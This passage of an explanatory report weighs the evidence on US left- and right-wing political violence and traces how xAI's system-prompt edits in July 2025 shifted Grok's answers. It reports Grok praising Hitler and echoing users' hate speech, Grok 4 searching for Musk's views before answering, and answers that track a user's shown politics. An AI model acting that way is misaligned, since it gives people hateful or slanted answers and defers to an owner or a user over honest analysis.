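Reclassifying disputed cases can also reduce the left-wing total. *Assessing the Extent of Political Violence in America* (2025), from The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, questions whether misogynist "incel" killers should count as right-wing and whether black nationalists should count as left-wing. Incels account for few of the right-wing deaths since 2016, but black nationalists and related groups account for 16 of Cato's 29 left-wing deaths, including five police officers shot in Dallas in 2016. The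 post still accepts the overall finding that right-wing violence is more common.

### What changed in 2025

Musk could have said that Grok's answer was out of date. In the first half of 2025, CSIS counted five left-wing incidents and one right-wing incident, the Minnesota shootings. It was the first time in more than 30 years that left-wing incidents had outnumbered right-wing ones. Byman and McCabe call explanations for the fall in right-wing incidents speculative, but suggest that some right-wing extremists saw less need for violence once the Trump administration had taken up their grievances.

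Nobody had published this comparison in June. One of the five left-wing incidents, an armed attack on an immigration detention centre in Texas, took place on 4 July, after Grok answered. The user had also asked about the whole period since 2016, and five incidents against one make very little difference over that period.

Just Security argues that the numbers are too small to show even a short-term trend, and that CSIS didn't clearly explain why it included some cases and not others. CSIS counted a woman who approached police at the Capitol with two Molotov cocktails and said she wanted to kill senior officials. But it left out a teenager from neo-Nazi online groups who allegedly killed his mother and stepfather as part of a plot to assassinate Trump. Just Security also lists other omitted cases, including a man accused of stalking the mayor of Salt Lake City over pride flags, and plots against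 an Islamic centre, a shopping mall and synagogues. Counting these five omitted cases as right-wing would bring the totals to six for the right and five for the left.

Byman and McCabe replied on the legal and security site Lawfare in December 2025 that critics who raised such problems "are not wrong". They agreed that a few borderline cases can change the apparent pattern when there are so few incidents, and said reasonable people can disagree about the case of the woman with the Molotov cocktails. They still defended collecting the data, as long as researchers are open about their methods.

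A much broader dataset from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, contains 154 plots and attacks in the same six months, 85% more than a year earlier. At least 20 targeted immigration officers or facilities and 13 targeted people protesting against the government, which might suggest left-wing and right-wing motives respectively. A Just Security article, co-written by someone who used to work on the dataset, cautions that each attacker's motive needs a closer look before anyone assigns these cases to a side.

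Later work supports a modest rise in left-wing violence. ISD, a research group that studies extremism, found in *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) that incidents linked to traditionally left-wing causes rose from two in 2024 to seven in 2025. HSToday's *The Left-Wing Threat*, which draws on START's profiles of 556 far-left extremists, finds neither a simple surge nor a simple decline. These findings fall far short of the hundred or more additional left-wing incidents needed to reverse the count since 2016.

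### Judging the two claims

The claim that right-wing violence was more deadly is true. Cato and CSIS use different rules and disagree about many individual killers, but both find that the right killed at least three times as many people as the left between 2016 and mid-2025. The right's total is still higher when all of the most disputed cases are counted in the way that favors Musk's position.

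The claim that right-wing violence was more frequent is well supported, but depends more on definitions. It holds for terrorist attacks and plots, and for fatal attacks alone, but might not hold if every act of politically motivated property damage were counted. Grok warned that definitions varied, but it should have said which kind of violence it was counting. In July, Grok gave the opposite answer, which could be right about frequency only under that broader count and would still be wrong about deaths.

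Musk was therefore wrong to call the answer "objectively false." He could have called the frequency claim too confident, or shown that Grok's second reply gave the wrong dates for its figures. Either complaint would have justified a more careful answer, but not the opposite answer.

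## What xAI changed in Grok after the June posts

PolitiFact reports that on 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users would notice a difference. Two days later xAI rewrote part of the system prompt for the bot that replies to posts on X, and revised the prompt several more times over the next nine days.

### New instructions and the posts of 8 July

On the evening of 6 July, xAI added new instructions for Grok, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a politically incorrect chatbot* (2025). For questions about current events, statistics or subjective claims, Grok had to consult "diverse sources representing all parties" and "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It was also told to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if it could substantiate them well. *Users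 accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that by the morning of 8 July users were complaining of a renewed tilt to the right.

That same day Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks in public replies. xAI switched the bot off in the afternoon. That night the company deleted the line about politically incorrect claims, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*. Musk said Grok made the remarks because it had been "too compliant" with users' requests.

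xAI published a longer explanation on 12 July. xAI traced the posts to an update in code "upstream" of the bot, which went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and stayed active for 16 hours. The fault, it said, was "independent of the underlying language model". Old code had added a set of discarded instructions to the prompt, and xAI ran experiments to find out which of them had done the damage. It blamed three, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines made Grok echo the leanings of the people it was replying to, including their hate speech.

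Patrick Hall, the data ethicist, had already told NPR that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. xAI's account is closer to his than it seems, because xAI cleared the language model but still blamed the wording of instructions. It remains unclear which instructions were responsible. Outsiders could see only the lines of 6 July, but xAI blamed text that, as Willison points out, is not in the history of its published prompts.

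The timing supports xAI's explanation. The published permission to be politically incorrect had been in place for about a day and a half before xAI noticed the posts, and the company restored a similar line on 12 July. But xAI did not publish its experiments, and the old code added its instructions to a prompt that already contained the permission, so the two could have caused the posts together. For 16 hours, Grok ran on instructions that were missing from the public prompt, so publishing the prompt did not make Grok's instructions fully transparent.

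### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI unveiled Grok 4 on Wednesday 9 July, and users soon noticed that it often looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed this with a question about whether humans should colonise Mars. When Willison asked which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches for abortion and immigration, though not for a question about the best type of mango. Asking "Who should one" support instead of "Who do you" support was enough to get a longer answer that drew on a range of sources.

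Grok 4's prompt had no instruction to consult Musk's views. Willison guessed that the model did so because it had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July. Grok's answers had openly contradicted Musk on political violence in June, but a few weeks later a newer model was following his views on other subjects, apparently without anyone at xAI having asked for this.

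In a comment added to the prompt by 13 July, xAI conceded that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised to fix the model itself. Until then, it relied on instructions. The X bot's answers had to "stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI also told Grok 4 to stop searching X and the web when a user asked about Grok's identity or preferences.

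### The conflicting reports about 15 July

Press reports disagree about what else xAI changed on 15 July. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says the company seemed to have removed Grok's permission to be politically incorrect and a line about its "fantastic" dry sense of humour. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

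xAI kept separate prompts for the X bot and for Grok 4, and Willison links to separate edits of each, so the reporters may have been reading different files. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the line about humour belonged to the X bot's prompt, which is also the one the Times was following. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduce xAI's published edits to it:

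| Date of edit | Change to the X bot's prompt |
|---|---|
| 9 July | xAI deletes the 6 July line on politically incorrect claims |
| 12 July | xAI adds a line saying that a response "can be politically incorrect" if well substantiated |
| 15 July | xAI deletes the line about dry humour and adds the one about independent analysis |

The first edit carries the date 9 July although reporters noticed it on the night of the 8th, presumably because of time zones.

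More likely, xAI replaced the 12 July text with something close to the 6 July text. BusinessGhana quotes an instruction to find "diverse sources representing all parties" and to treat media viewpoints as biased. It presents the instruction as new, but xAI had first added it on 6 July. Someone who compared the new prompt only with the one just before it would have seen a permission disappear, but would have missed the return of an older version. The edits that Neumann and colleagues reproduce do not establish whether the old permission also returned to the X bot's prompt.

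On 11 July, Willison posted a copy of Grok 4's prompt under the username simonw (2025). It still allowed politically incorrect claims, although xAI had already deleted the line permitting them from the X bot's prompt. By 13 July the Grok 4 prompt also required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". *Don't Change My View* (2025), a September paper on detecting ideological bias, reprints a Grok 4 prompt that contains both the permission and an instruction to take a "non-partisan viewpoint" on subjective political questions.

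### The New York Times test

In September 2025 The New York Times published a test of how these edits had affected Grok's answers. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They used xAI's API, the interface for programmers, and supplied the system prompts xAI had used on different dates.

By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData quotes. The trend to the right was interrupted once, just after the antisemitic posts, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. xAI had removed the line about politically incorrect claims by then. On 8 July Grok said there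 were "potentially infinite" genders. Under the 11 July prompt, which included a warning not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* gives Grok's answers to the question that started the dispute, whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer, saying it could not do so "without neutral statistics". Under the prompt of 6 July, it replied that "data and analysis suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents". The new prompt contained no figures on violence. Its instructions on how to treat sources and controversial claims were enough to turn a refusal into an answer that the main datasets on terrorism contradict.

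The Times also tested the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have these instructions. Its answers to the same political questions were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This is good evidence that the public version's slant came mostly from the prompt rather than the underlying model.

The Times could not recreate what a user of X would have seen, because a question sent through the API arrives without the thread around it. When asked about political violence on X in June, Grok had neither refused to answer nor blamed the left. The published prompts also could not capture hidden instructions like those of 8 July. Forty-one questions is a small set, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single changed answer means less than the overall pattern. If the reporters used one model throughout, the comparison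 isolates the effect of the prompt well, but it would miss any change that xAI made through retraining.

### How far Musk's complaint explains the change

xAI added the new lines 19 days after Musk wrote that he was "working on it". Their content matches what he had been saying. He had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and the prompt now told it to assume that media viewpoints were biased. He had asked users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", a phrase that *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* recalls in its report on the new prompt, and Grok now had permission to make politically incorrect claims if it could support them.

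At least one other Grok answer changed after Musk objected to it, as WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was "low fertility rates", a longstanding concern of his.

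Musk's complaints therefore very likely led to the July prompt, but it is less certain that the answer on political violence did so by itself. Musk had also objected to several other sources that Grok cited, and a general instruction about the media would address all of those complaints. xAI has not explained why it chose this wording, and no published account identifies who wrote it. The prompt does not mention political violence, so the new answer may have been a side effect that nobody at xAI had checked. A third of the answers moved left, which suggests that the company had only rough control over the results.

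### Prompts and answers since July 2025

Later changes are harder to follow. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025 the scores on Grok's website ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, with a mean of 71.0, although xAI had announced no new version. The mean score through the API was 24.8 both times. On 7 November Musk shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI documented nothing. The Times test also relied on the API, so its results may not reflect how Grok answered on the website.

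As of September 2026, xAI still listed its published prompts as last updated on 18 November 2025. An unofficial archive kept by elifuzz (2026) contains a February 2026 prompt that instructs Grok not to search for or rely on Musk's beliefs when a user wants its personal opinion on a contentious political topic. The prompt also bars Grok from blatantly endorsing parties. It instructs Grok to push back when a user disputes a fact Grok is confident about, unless the subject is political. Because of that exception, someone who rejected a correct answer about political violence might meet less resistance than Musk did in June 2025.

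*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July, in conversations about abortion with simulated users of different political identities. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question and the first message pressing it for a view. Grok 4.3 took a position with 34% of strongly liberal users at the opening question, and it also took one with conservatives more often than Grok 3 did. When the same users then asked about gun control, Grok's answers matched the political identity they had shown on abortion, which no other system's answers did. Two people asking Grok about political violence might therefore get different answers depending on what they had said earlier, but the study did not test that question or show whether xAI intended the change between versions.

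There is less evidence about Grok's accuracy, which Musk said he aimed to improve. *Asking Grok* (2026) cites research by Renault, Mosleh and Rand that found Grok's replies on X agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time. Musk might not accept fact-checkers as the standard, and one overall figure cannot show whether Grok became more or less accurate after July 2025.

### What became of the retraining plan

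There is no public evidence that xAI carried out the larger plan. The company does not appear to have said that it trained Grok 4, or any later model, on a rewritten corpus or on the divisive facts that users sent in.

Grok 4, which was supposed to do the rewriting, is very unlikely to have been the retrained model. xAI unveiled it less than three weeks after Musk announced the plan, which was far too little time to rewrite a corpus and then pretrain a large model on it. The neutral answers the Times got from the version without xAI's instructions also show no sign of training on a corpus rewritten to suit Musk's politics.

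On 12 July, Musk wrote on X that he had spent several hours trying to solve Grok's problems through the system prompt, but that too much garbage was coming in at the level of the foundation model. He expected the next foundation model to be much better because xAI was being far more selective about its training data, instead of using the entire internet. Leaving pages out is much easier than rewriting them, as he had planned in June, and it cannot insert new errors into a text. But someone still has to decide what counts as garbage, and a filter that removed the news coverage Musk distrusts could shift Grok's answers on political violence even if no article was rewritten.

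In September 2025, Musk discussed the rewriting idea again on the All-In podcast, where David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, suggested that xAI publish the corrected material as "Grokipedia". Musk then announced an online encyclopedia of that name, and xAI launched it on 27 October with more than 800,000 articles. Musk said his team had instructed Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and change their content. Grokipedia therefore applies the June plan's method to a small part of the corpus, and it is the only large product of that method that outsiders can inspect.

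*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. Much of Grokipedia was highly derivative of Wikipedia, although its articles were much longer. Articles on elected officials and controversial subjects differed more from their Wikipedia versions than other articles did. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted. For example, it cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times. Citations of such sources were still a small share of the total.

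Grokipedia's political lean seems milder than some of those citations suggest. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews earlier work that found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. But the two earlier studies of political ideology covered only 6 and 395 pairs of articles. The review also notes that researchers have found bias in many Wikipedia articles on US politics, which gives Musk's complaint about Wikipedia some support.

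Marcus doubted that anyone could automate the correction of so much text. With Grokipedia, xAI did automate the rewriting, but the corrections are uneven. Larry Sanger, a co-founder and critic of Wikipedia, found that Grokipedia's article about him contained accurate material that Wikipedia lacked, but also made-up claims. The article on the Canadian singer Feist copied Wikipedia's and added that her father had died in May 2021, citing an article from 2017. A model trained on that page would learn the added claim as readily as the rest.

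Grok also reviews the changes that readers suggest, and by early 2026 it was proposing more than three-quarters of the edits itself. Both kinds of editing stopped in late April 2026 and did not resume until September, so readers had no way to get errors corrected during those months.

There is no public evidence that xAI has trained Grok on Grokipedia. Other companies' chatbots, including ChatGPT, have cited Grokipedia, but a chatbot can find a page by searching the web without having trained on it. Even if xAI did train Grok on it, Grokipedia would fall far short of the "entire corpus of human knowledge". It had about 5.6 million articles in early 2026. At a generous 10,000 tokens each, that is 56 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the 15.5 trillion used to train Kimi K2.
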